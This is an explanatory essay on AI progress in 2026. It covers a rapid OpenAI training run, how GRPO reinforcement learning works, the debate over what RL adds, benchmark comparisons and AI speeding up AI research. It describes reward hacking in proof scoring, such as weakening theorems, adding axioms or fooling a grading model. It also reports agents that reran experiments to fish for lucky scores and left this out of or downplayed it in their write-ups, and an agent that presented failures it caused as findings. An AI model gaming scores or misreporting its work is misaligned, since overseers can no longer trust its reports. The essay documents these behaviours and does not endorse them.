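Pretraining from scratch is very hard to fit into four days. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told reporters that the company had used more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips used to train models) to pretrain Astra, according to Yicai's *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026; roughly, "After training on more than 100,000 GPUs, OpenAI's new model still faces safety challenges"). If that took three months, OpenAI would have needed about 2.25 million of the same chips to do the same amount of work in four days. That is roughly the number it planned to run across all the Stargate data centers under development in July 2025, according to a company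 statement quoted by Thompson (2026) in *GPT 6*. OpenAI would then still have had to turn a raw text predictor into an agent that follows instructions, uses tools and works with others. A much smaller model could finish pretraining in four days, but it would have to beat Astra with a small fraction of Astra's training.

RL on an existing model fits much better, and OpenAI had such a run planned. On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company wrote that it had paused RL on its latest models for two weeks to strengthen its security, and that its "largest planned frontier RL run" was still on hold. Liu Xiaojie (2026) reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (roughly "Slamming on the brakes: OpenAI suspends frontier model training for two weeks") that Altman said a new model was still coming soon but the hold would affect later releases.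 The postponed run was therefore probably for a successor to Astra. Ten days after the post, OpenAI began training a model it later called "next-generation".

These may not have been the same run. OpenAI did not say in its September 8 announcement that it had lifted the hold. It was also doing smaller training runs in August to test its safeguards, and the August 28 model could have come from one of those.

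Thompson's dates are weak confirmation. He writes that pretraining ended around July and that RL paused on August 14 and resumed on August 28, but he lists these dates under Astra and cites no source. They also don't fit OpenAI's account. On August 18, when a pause that started on August 14 would have been only four days old, the company described the two-week pause as already done. Liu wrote the next day that some of the work had resumed. Thompson may have worked backward from the August 28 date in OpenAI's announcement.

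A run that mixed RL with other training would fit the pace about as well as pure RL. Labs often continue pretraining on selected material, such as mathematics and code, before they start RL. They can also train a new model on good solutions written by an older one. Both methods can change a model quickly, and an outsider would see the same sudden improvement as with RL alone.

On August 28, OpenAI most likely started a later stage of training, with RL as a large part of it, on a model it had already pretrained. This is an inference from the timing that OpenAI has not confirmed. Even if it is right, RL may not account for most of the improvement. The "step change" was probably a comparison with Astra, and a model with better pretraining could have been well ahead of Astra before any RL.

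### One step of reinforcement learning

OpenAI does not disclose its RL algorithm. The best-known public one for reasoning models is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

The model receives a problem and writes a group of answers to it, say eight. A scorer gives each answer a number, which in the simplest case is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

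advantage = (score − group mean) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose two of the eight answers are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The algorithm changes the weights to make each token in the correct answers slightly more probable where it occurred, and each token in the wrong answers slightly less probable, in proportion to the advantage. To keep one lucky group of answers from changing the model too much, the algorithm stops encouraging a change once a token's probability has moved by a set proportion, often 20%. It does this for many problems at once, and the updated model then writes the next set of answers.

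Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. If only one of the eight answers is correct, its advantage is about 2.65, compared with 1.73 for each correct answer when two are correct. But if all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a 1% chance of success per try will produce at least one correct answer in about 8% of its groups of eight, while a model with a 0.01% chance will do so in fewer than one group in a thousand.

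RL of this kind therefore works on problems that the model can already solve occasionally. An open problem far beyond the model is nearly useless for training. The lab needs problems of intermediate difficulty, and new ones as the model improves and the old ones become easy. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* describes this as a main obstacle to doing more RL. Pretraining could draw on the whole internet, but developers have to construct most RL tasks from scratch.

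Time is another constraint. Noam Brown of OpenAI, who worked on the 2025 Olympiad model, explained in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that testing a model that thinks for 1,500 hours takes 1,500 hours. Training has the same limit, because the algorithm can't score an attempt until the model has finished it. If each attempt took three hours and each step had to wait for the one before, only 32 steps would fit into four days. Labs avoid this wait by letting attempts overlap with updates, but then the model learns from answers that slightly older versions of it wrote.

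If RL did cause a step change in four days, the attempts the model learned from were probably much shorter than its later work on open problems. The model would then have learned habits on short problems, such as checking each claim and abandoning a bad approach early, and those habits would also have worked on problems thousands of times as long. That would be an important fact about RL, but OpenAI has published nothing to confirm it.

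### How to score a proof, and how to cheat

A proof needs a scorer that can judge an argument. A weak scorer leads to what OpenAI calls reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what the task was meant to teach it. RL is very prone to this because the model makes an enormous number of attempts, and if one gets a high score by cheating, the algorithm makes the cheat more likely.

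The model writes its proof in Lean and scores 1 if Lean's kernel accepts it. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta, Sartran et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way, using a language model to turn about a million problems in ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements for practice. The kernel is very hard to fool, but a model can still score without proving the intended theorem. If a translation error makes a problem trivial, the model gets full marks for proving the trivial version. If the model can edit the whole file, it may weaken the theorem or add a convenient axiom. Practice is also limited because Lean's library barely covers some areas of mathematics.

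**A grading model** is a second language model that reads a proof in ordinary mathematical prose and scores it. It can handle any subject, but it may accept a false step if the proof sounds confident, cites a theorem that doesn't exist, or hides a gap in a long calculation. Over thousands of training steps, the writing model can get better at producing proofs the grader accepts without getting any better at mathematics.

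DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public attempt to solve this. Its grader gives 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps and 0 for one with a fatal error. Early versions of the grader sometimes gave the right score but reported errors that weren't there, so the researchers trained another model to check them. They also rewarded the proof-writing model for judging its own proofs honestly. The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad, which shows that RL on proofs written in prose can work.

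A rubric is more specific. It lists what a proof of a particular problem has to contain and how many points each part is worth, and a grading model checks the items one by one. This makes the scores more consistent. But a model can learn to mention every item without proving any of them, and a correct proof by an unexpected route may get almost no points. Nobody can write a good rubric for an open problem, because its proof is unknown.

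OpenAI's Olympiad team chose not to use Lean. Brown told Sequoia Capital that the priority was general reasoning, and Alex Wei said that informal reasoning can address far more of the world than can be formalized. Wei's early evidence for the method was progress on tasks that are hard to verify, which convinced some skeptical colleagues. The team didn't explain how it scored proofs during training, and we don't know whether the August 28 model learned by the same method.

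The Olympiad model also returned "no answer" for the one problem it failed, after using a lot of computing on it. A scoring rule can encourage a model to give up by penalizing wrong proofs. Suppose a correct proof scores 1, giving up scores 0 and a wrong proof scores −1. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, submitting a proof earns *p* − (1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is above one half. If wrong proofs and giving up both score 0, submitting a proof never scores worse than giving up, however unlikely the proof is to be right. OpenAI didn't disclose its scoring rule, but a model that attempts 4,000 open problems and fails at most of them needs a rule that similarly discourages wrong proofs, or mathematicians will have to read thousands of them.

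### The First Proof attempts of February 2026

OpenAI had already seen a model improve at research mathematics during training. The model was still being trained when the first round of First Proof came out, which, like the second, consisted of ten problems with unpublished solutions. OpenAI researcher James R. Lee described what happened in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026).

The training was mainly meant to make the model's thinking more rigorous, so that it could work for many hours and still be confident in its conclusions. Lee tried it on the problems over a weekend, and it solved numbers 9 and 10. As training continued, it solved at least three more by OpenAI's estimate, including number 6 and, two days later, number 4. Lee found it incredible to "watch a model get tangibly smarter day by day."

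Lee didn't mention RL either. But pretraining on general text doesn't focus mainly on rigor, and this model could already write research-level proofs, so it was almost certainly in a later stage of training. The episode makes it much easier to believe that such training can produce a visible improvement within four days.

But it is weak evidence about the size of the effect. First Proof's rules did not allow human help, but OpenAI's researchers gave the model some. They suggested that newer versions of the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. After hearing from experts, they asked the model to expand or clarify passages in some proofs. They also passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking and style, and for some problems a person picked the best of a few attempts. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics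 research* reported that the researchers had not kept clear records of the transcripts. OpenAI later said it had a prompting method that would give similar results without human help, but it had tested the method on only one of the proofs by then.

The model also got more tries as the days went by. If it had a 20% chance of solving a problem on each try and never improved, five tries would give it a 67% chance of solving it. Some of the three later solutions could therefore have come from repeated tries, or from hints about what had nearly worked before. The counts are also small, at two out of ten and then five out of ten.

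The count also changed after OpenAI published its attempts on February 14. At first, OpenAI believed its proof of problem 2 was probably correct. Six days later, after the organizers' commentary and further analysis by others, it concluded the proof was wrong. It still thought five proofs had "a high chance of being correct". OpenAI admitted the process was "not as clean as we would like". The August 28 model's results are much better documented, at least where a Lean certificate exists, but OpenAI has not released a day-by-day record.

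### Does RL add ability, or make existing ability more reliable?

Researchers have argued about this since early 2025. Most published experiments compare a base model, which has only been pretrained, with the same model after RL. They count how many problems each model solves at least once in *k* tries, a measure called pass@*k*.

Yue, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for reliability in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They tested several families of open models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with up to 1,024 tries per problem on the hardest mathematics sets. The RL models were clearly better with one try, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of tries grew. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights beat its RL version by about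 9 percentage points at 128 tries.

For example, suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of 80 problems out of 100 and no chance on the other 20. After RL, it has a 90% chance on 60 of the problems and no chance on the rest. With one try at each problem, the base model solves about 8 and the RL model about 54. With 100 tries, the base model solves almost all 80, while the RL model still solves only 60. RL has made the model far more useful, but it has also eliminated some unusual approaches that occasionally worked.

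*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) also supported this view. Karan and Du did not change the base model's weights, only how they sampled answers from it, favoring answers with a high overall probability under the model. This nearly matched RL on a standard set of mathematics problems and did slightly better on a programming test. Much of what RL seemed to have taught was apparently already in the base model.

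The main reply is that most of these RL runs were short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao, Lu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a small model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems from mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model reliably solved some puzzles that the starting model failed however many tries it got, which is hard to describe as better reliability. But on some mathematics tests where the starting model was already good, success over many tries stalled or fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. The starting model had also already learned from a stronger reasoning model's solutions, so it wasn't a true base model.

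Wen, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) objected to the measure. Answers to contest problems are often small whole numbers, so a model that guesses a thousand times will sometimes get one right with faulty reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, they counted a correct answer only if a grading model also accepted the reasoning. By this measure, the RL model stayed ahead of the base model on recent contest problems, even at large numbers of tries. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection, and found valid reasoning by the base model on most of the hard problems they checked by hand. But Wen and colleagues' stricter measure is more relevant to research mathematics, where you can't guess a proof.

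*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Xiang Yue, 2025) is the most convincing attempt to reconcile these results. The researchers trained small models from scratch on synthetic reasoning problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. RL improved success over many tries only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the RL problems were at the edge of what the model could do. It made models more reliable on problems that were already well covered, and did little on kinds of problems that pretraining had barely touched. This fits how GRPO calculates its updates, since a model can't learn from a group of answers that all fail.

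### How far RL scales

Khatri, Madaan, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) asked a more practical question in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*: if you keep adding computing power, how good does the model get? They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments and found that the success rate follows an S-shaped curve,

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

Here C is the computing used so far, R₀ is the starting success rate, and A is the ceiling the success rate approaches. C_mid is the computing needed to get halfway from R₀ to A, and B controls how steeply the rate climbs. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and B is 1. It reaches 40% at C_mid, 50% after three times as much computing, and 56% after nine times as much.

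The researchers fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, and it predicted the second half well. They also found that different training recipes can have different ceilings, while many details, such as how to normalize the advantage, mostly affect how quickly a run reaches its ceiling.

An S-shaped curve rises sharply near its middle, so a sharp rise in the first few days doesn't show where the ceiling is. OpenAI's remark on September 8 that performance was still improving suggests only that the model had not reached its ceiling by day 11.

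The study's largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs provides that much in one hour and 96 times as much in four days. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many chips it used for the August 28 model, but if the number was similar to what it used to pretrain Astra, the first four days were a huge run by the standards of published research. The experiments on what RL adds are tiny by the same standards. Nvidia's 2,000 steps with a small model can show that RL can add something new, but not how much it adds at OpenAI's scale.

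### What proofs of open problems add to the dispute

The August 28 model's proofs are evidence against the simplest version of the reliability view, in which RL only helps a model find solutions it has already seen. Nobody had written a proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, so the model cannot have memorized one. The recursive code in its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture also doesn't look like anything experts recognize.

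But Yue and colleagues claimed that the base model could have found the same solutions with enough tries, not that models only repeat their training data. A proof can be new to mathematics and still be within the base model's reach. Several of the best results also combine known ideas in new ways, which is what you would expect from a model that learned the ideas in pretraining and then learned in RL to combine them without mistakes. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a small-scale version of this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They taught a model some invented operations on strings of text, then used RL to train it to combine two at a time. The model could then combine more than two, which it had never practiced. Ordinary training on worked examples of the same combinations did not have this effect.

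For long proofs, the difference between reliability and ability may not matter much. Suppose a proof's steps are independent and the proof fails if any one of them is wrong.

| Chance that each step is right | Proof of 100 steps | Proof of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | practically zero |
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |

With 95% reliability per step, a model needs about 170 tries on average to finish a proof of 100 steps, and in practice it will never finish one of 1,000. With 99.9%, it finishes the longer proof in about one try out of three. Real models can notice and fix their mistakes, so the table exaggerates the effect, but a model that has only become more careful can solve problems that were out of reach before. In theory the base model could write the same proof, since it gives every possible text some tiny probability, but no lab could run enough tries to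 get it.

The best public measurement of the August 28 model against another model is consistent with both sides. On the selected open problems in OpenAI's September 8 chart, Yicai put the August 28 model's highest success rate at nearly 48%, almost three times Astra's best, which implies about 16% for Astra. (Leech and colleagues' 45% is probably a different reading of the same chart.) Extra tries alone would probably not have closed that gap. When Epoch AI spent 11 times as much on Astra's attempts at its Erdős conjectures, the number solved rose only from two to five. So the August 28 model probably had a real advantage over Astra on these problems. But both models were finished or nearly finished, so comparing them doesn't show what RL added. That would require results for the August 28 model's own base model on the same problems, which OpenAI has not published.

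### Other explanations for the gains

Besides RL, a better base model is the most serious explanation for the pace. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described GPT-5.5 in April as "a new base" and "a new pre-train", as quoted by Thompson, and by summer the company had pretrained Astra on more chips than it had ever used. It could have had another new base by late August. The results on OpenAI's Astra release page suggest how much can change between model generations. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7% of tasks within four attempts, and Astra solved 88.0% in one. OpenAI hasn't said how much of that improvement came from RL.

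However, OpenAI has made a great deal of progress without a new base model. SemiAnalysis pointed out that the company had kept up with its rivals for a year using an older base, through RL and other post-training. If it could do that in 2025 with less computing power, a large improvement on Astra's base in 2026 would not be surprising.

The architecture may have changed too. According to *Astra* (Reece, 2026), The Information reported in early September that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a design that passes information through the same block of the network several times. This lets a model do more reasoning internally before it writes anything. Jakub Pachocki responded to the safety concerns raised by the report, but in the passage Reece quoted he neither confirmed nor denied the design. If the August 28 model uses more of this internal repetition, or a better version of it, that could explain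 some of its advantage.

Inference compute explains part of the Navier–Stokes result and much less of the others. Forkast quoted Sébastien Bubeck as saying OpenAI had put an "unprecedented amount of resources on a single task". The 88 hours were inference, with agents using the model while its training went on separately, although Forkast went on to describe a future that depends on "massive, multi-day training runs". Most of the October results took one agent and a few hours, which is well within what OpenAI could have given Astra. The effects of RL and inference compute are also hard to separate completely, because a base model that thinks for three hours tends to wander or repeat itself, and RL is a large part of what teaches a model to use the time well.

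OpenAI was already using teams of agents before September. Brown told Sequoia Capital that the 2025 Olympiad system had a multi-agent component, and in August OpenAI showed visitors 16 Astra agents dividing a research problem among themselves, according to a TIME report that Thompson quotes. Teamwork may have been essential for Navier–Stokes, but it can't explain proofs that a single agent found.

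The choice of problems could explain much of the apparent pace. OpenAI has not released a run of Astra on the same 4,000 or so problems. Since Claude Fable could solve half of Astra's ten, models that OpenAI had finished training months earlier may also have been able to produce some of the 372 results.

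## Does the pace mean that frontier AI as a whole is advancing faster?

Almost all of the August 28 model's published results are in mathematics or theoretical computer science. Anthropic had comparable results within six weeks of the Navier–Stokes proof, so OpenAI was not the only company with this ability. It is much less clear that AI progress has sped up in other fields, or that later models will keep improving faster than earlier ones did.

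### Comparable results from Anthropic

In October both companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many other results in computer science had assumed. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a logic problem also used in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Before October, with the best known algorithms, each extra variable in a large formula made the worst case take about 1.3 times as long, and most experts thought some fixed factor above 1 was unavoidable. On October 26, OpenAI published an algorithm without any such factor, along with a Lean proof (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. If that date is right, Claude can't have copied OpenAI's published proof. Anthropic may have heard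 a rumor about the problem, as OpenAI did about Navier–Stokes, but a rumor would not have supplied the algorithm.

Anthropic's later results were at least as impressive. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November went well beyond the August 28 model's theorem about the zeta function. On November 30 Anthropic published an internal model's work on lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption that should resist quantum computers. The work included a new attack, according to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). On December 2 the company posted a five-page counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, according to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

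OpenAI also released more results on October 26, including the local smoothing conjecture and half of the Yang–Mills Millennium Prize problem. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes the Yang–Mills result. These results are evidence of further growth only if a newer model produced them. If they came from the August 28 model, as the 372 result families of October 6 did, they are more output from the same training run.

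### How much AI speeds up AI research

OpenAI had a stronger model than Astra at work on September 1, two days before it began releasing Astra, but that two-day gap exaggerates the pace. An internal version of Astra had already produced the ten results that OpenAI published on August 1, so the two models were at least a month apart inside the company. Going by the release dates in Epoch AI's data, OpenAI released a new numbered version about every eight weeks between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Astra. A company on that schedule will usually be training its next model before it has finished testing the last one.

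A better argument for acceleration is that the labs now use AI to build AI. In a post on September 6, OpenAI said that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported several other figures from the post:

- The median researcher spent more than $600 a day on computing for agents, and those at the 90th percentile spent more than $7,000.
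- Researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.
- More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

The company also said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

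OpenAI's 3.1 figure counts days of effort, although Kahn described it as days of research output. An agent that spends a day on a bad idea still adds a workday to the total. People still set the priorities and judge the results, and high-level planning is only a tiny share of the work they give agents. If people have to do a quarter of the work at their old speed, even infinitely fast agents can't make the whole process more than four times as fast.

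The August 28 model did not contribute to the mid-August figure because its training had not started, but earlier models may well have helped build it. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to debug training systems and run experiments, and that token output per researcher more than doubled with that model. If each model speeds up work on the next, progress can compound. AI researchers call this process recursive self-improvement (RSI).

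The most direct attempt to measure this effect concerns Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had unusually deep access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR found capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase.

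That is important evidence for faster growth, but outsiders can't check much of it. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and METR's researchers were very uncertain about how to combine it.

### Epoch AI's capabilities index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, which gives a common scale for comparing progress across fields. Epoch statistically estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of all the models that have taken it, so a good score on a hard benchmark counts for more. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

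According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall on this index, two points above Claude Fable 5.1 and four above GPT-5.6 Sol. Its mathematics score was a record 170, meaning that it did as well on mathematics benchmarks as you would expect from a model with an overall score of 170. In software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

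The best overall score has been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, these gaps put Astra roughly three and a half months further ahead in mathematics than overall, and two or three months behind its rival in software engineering.

Results on individual benchmarks are much more uneven. OpenAI's launch figures for Astra show huge improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol on some benchmarks and barely noticeable ones on others.

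| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific computing | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | Hacking | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| HealthBench Professional | Medicine | 60.5% | 63.4% |
| MedChemBench | Medicinal chemistry | 47.4% | 49.3% |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 72.7% | 74.1% |
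| LifeSciBench | Life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% |

A different choice of benchmarks can erase the improvement. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave Astra a score of 61 on the company's general index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Fable 5.1. Astra gained six points on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, but scored lower on customer support, scientific programming and a set of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations.

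The test setup also affects scores. Astra scored 99.9% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's system. With the standard setup it scored 62.7%, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). OpenAI says it changed two settings to better match real use, and that neither change was specific to this benchmark. Still, the 37-point difference is far larger than most of the improvements in the table.

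The unevenness continued into November. SemiAnalysis' GDPx benchmark has tasks from 11 fields that its creators expect to be especially valuable, including chip design, biology, finance and law. When *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced the benchmark, the best model scored just 12%. GPT-6.2 Astra took the lead later that month, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) called it bad at software engineering.

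The August 28 model has no published score on any of these tests. If its gains over Astra were as uneven as Astra's over GPT-5.6 Sol, it could have been much better than Astra at mathematics but only slightly better at medicine.

### A jump or a faster climb?

Even a large improvement in every field would not prove that progress had sped up. When a strong new model first appears, no one can tell whether it is a one-off jump, after which progress will continue at the old rate, or an early sign that the rate has risen.

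Suppose the usual trend of 14 points a year predicts a best score of 166, and a new model scores 171. The extra five points could be a one-time jump, or the rate could have doubled to 28 points a year about four months ago.

| | Old trend | One-off jump | Doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the model appears | 166 | 171 | 171 |
| 3 months later | 169.5 | 174.5 | 178 |
| 6 months later | 173 | 178 | 185 |
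| 12 months later | 180 | 185 | 199 |

Epoch's scores have a margin of error of about three points in each direction, so telling the two explanations apart would take several more models and perhaps six months. A single training run adds only one data point. Tracking the model's improvement during training wouldn't help much either, because how quickly one model learns is different from how quickly each generation overtakes the last.

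A count of solved problems can also jump while the underlying ability grows steadily. On some benchmarks, a small rise in general capability produces a large rise in the score because many of the problems are about equally hard, so models become able to solve them at around the same time. The August 28 model's success rate on OpenAI's selected open problems was about three times Astra's. If those problems are also about equally hard, a gain of around five points on Epoch's index, or about four months of ordinary progress, might be enough to explain the difference.

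The index did speed up once before. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Whether it has sped up again depends on where you split the data:

| Split at | Points per year before | Points per year after, up to Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 14.8 | 14.9 |
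| GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | 12.8 | 17.3 |

Splitting the data at August 2025 shows no acceleration, but with a split two months later, recent progress is about 35% faster than earlier progress. This is because GPT-5 Pro scored almost the same as GPT-5, so the later split moves two months of little progress from the "after" period to the "before" period. The later rates are also uncertain by about a point a year, since Epoch recalculates all the scores as new results come in. Up to Astra's release, the public data are consistent with steady growth or a modest acceleration, but they give little support to a doubling of the pace across the industry.

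This does not necessarily conflict with METR's estimate for Anthropic. Epoch's scores for Anthropic's best public models rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The later rate is 1.7 times the earlier one, well inside METR's range. But in September 2025 Anthropic was three points behind GPT-5, and by the following June it was slightly ahead of everyone. Without those three points of catching up, its later rate would have been only about 1.4 times the earlier one. METR also saw confidential evidence that could justify its higher figure.

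METR's best-known measure is also consistent with steady growth. METR gives models tasks that people have also done, and records how long the people took. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of the tasks that the best models could complete had been doubling every four months. When Epoch launched its index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every 4.3 months. Growth with a constant doubling time is very fast, but by this measure it isn't accelerating.

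Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements on November 20 with longer and more open-ended tasks. They tested only public models, and the full title of their post adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". That makes it hard to detect a change in the rate of progress, because a benchmark can't show an acceleration once the best models score close to full marks.

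### Can a model invent a training method?

For AI to speed up its own development without much human help, models would have to not only carry out tasks but also come up with good research ideas. Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether they can in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a study for Epoch AI. They asked agents to invent a technique for the later stages of training that would beat a strong existing method. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access.

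Each agent's technique was compared with self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO came from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen in training. The score was the technique's improvement over the existing method divided by SDPO's improvement over that method.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35%, but its technique made training much slower. When the researchers compared the methods after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

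Both models also exaggerated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described these runs in its working as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its write-up. A lab that used such agents would need people to check everything they reported.

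Astra and Fable 5.1 came out during the study, and both had apparently learned about SDPO in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory, but still didn't match the original paper. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. So implementing the idea was difficult, as well as having it.

The test sets a high bar, because SDPO is a successful method that most human researchers with 3,000 GPU-hours would not have invented either. Epoch has also tried only one such task so far. But the result helps explain how agents can do three times as many workdays as people without tripling the pace of research. Agents can write code and run experiments all day, but people still come up with most of the ideas.

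METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported.

### Real work at Epoch AI

Epoch also tested models on its own employees' jobs. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) used five categories of regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. They graded the output by the standards they would apply to a colleague, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand over the task.

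In October, Astra and Fable 5.1 led with an average of 65%, but their work on every task would still have needed revision. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. The agents generally did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that needed judgment.

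Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with those two models and four others. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the employee standard. So leading on benchmarks doesn't yet mean a model can do an employee's work unaided.

Scores on this test can understate progress, though, because Epoch removes tasks once a model can do them. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to get it right most of the time, and now partly automates this kind of chart-making in its daily work.

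### Why mathematics may move first

Mathematics is unusually well suited to today's AI. A problem fits into a few lines of text, and the model can do all the work on a computer, without a laboratory, patients or a factory, and without waiting weeks for cells to grow. Lean can then check the finished proof cheaply.

Luck also matters less in proving theorems than in experimental research. An unhelpful training method can look good after enough repeated runs, as it did in Epoch's test, and a person has to catch the mistake. Lean rejects a false proof however often the model submits it, so a lab can run thousands of attempts at a theorem and discard the failures. Doing the same with experiments would produce many convincing flukes.

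Easy checking also helps with training, since reinforcement learning needs a reliable score. Newsroom America contrasted code and mathematics with work such as choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define and may take a long time to confirm.

Astra's launch results partly fit this explanation. The model improved greatly at hacking, where an attack on a program either works or doesn't, and very little in medicine and the life sciences. Software engineering fits less well. Programs can often test other programs automatically, yet Astra's score on DeepSWE rose by only 1.4 points. One possible reason is that labs have trained models on code for years and have already made the easy gains. Another is that code can pass its tests and still be badly designed.

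Theoretical physics is the field most likely to follow, because so much of it is mathematics. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 had solved two open problems in the field. It also quoted Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, calling the model "jagged AGI". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, and "jagged" means it is brilliant at some tasks and poor at others.

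How far the August 28 model's pace will carry over to other fields depends on what is holding them back. If the main obstacle is grading, labs can develop better graders, and progress could follow fairly quickly. If it is the time that physical experiments take, a much more intelligent model would help choose better experiments but would still have to wait for the results.

### How forecasts changed

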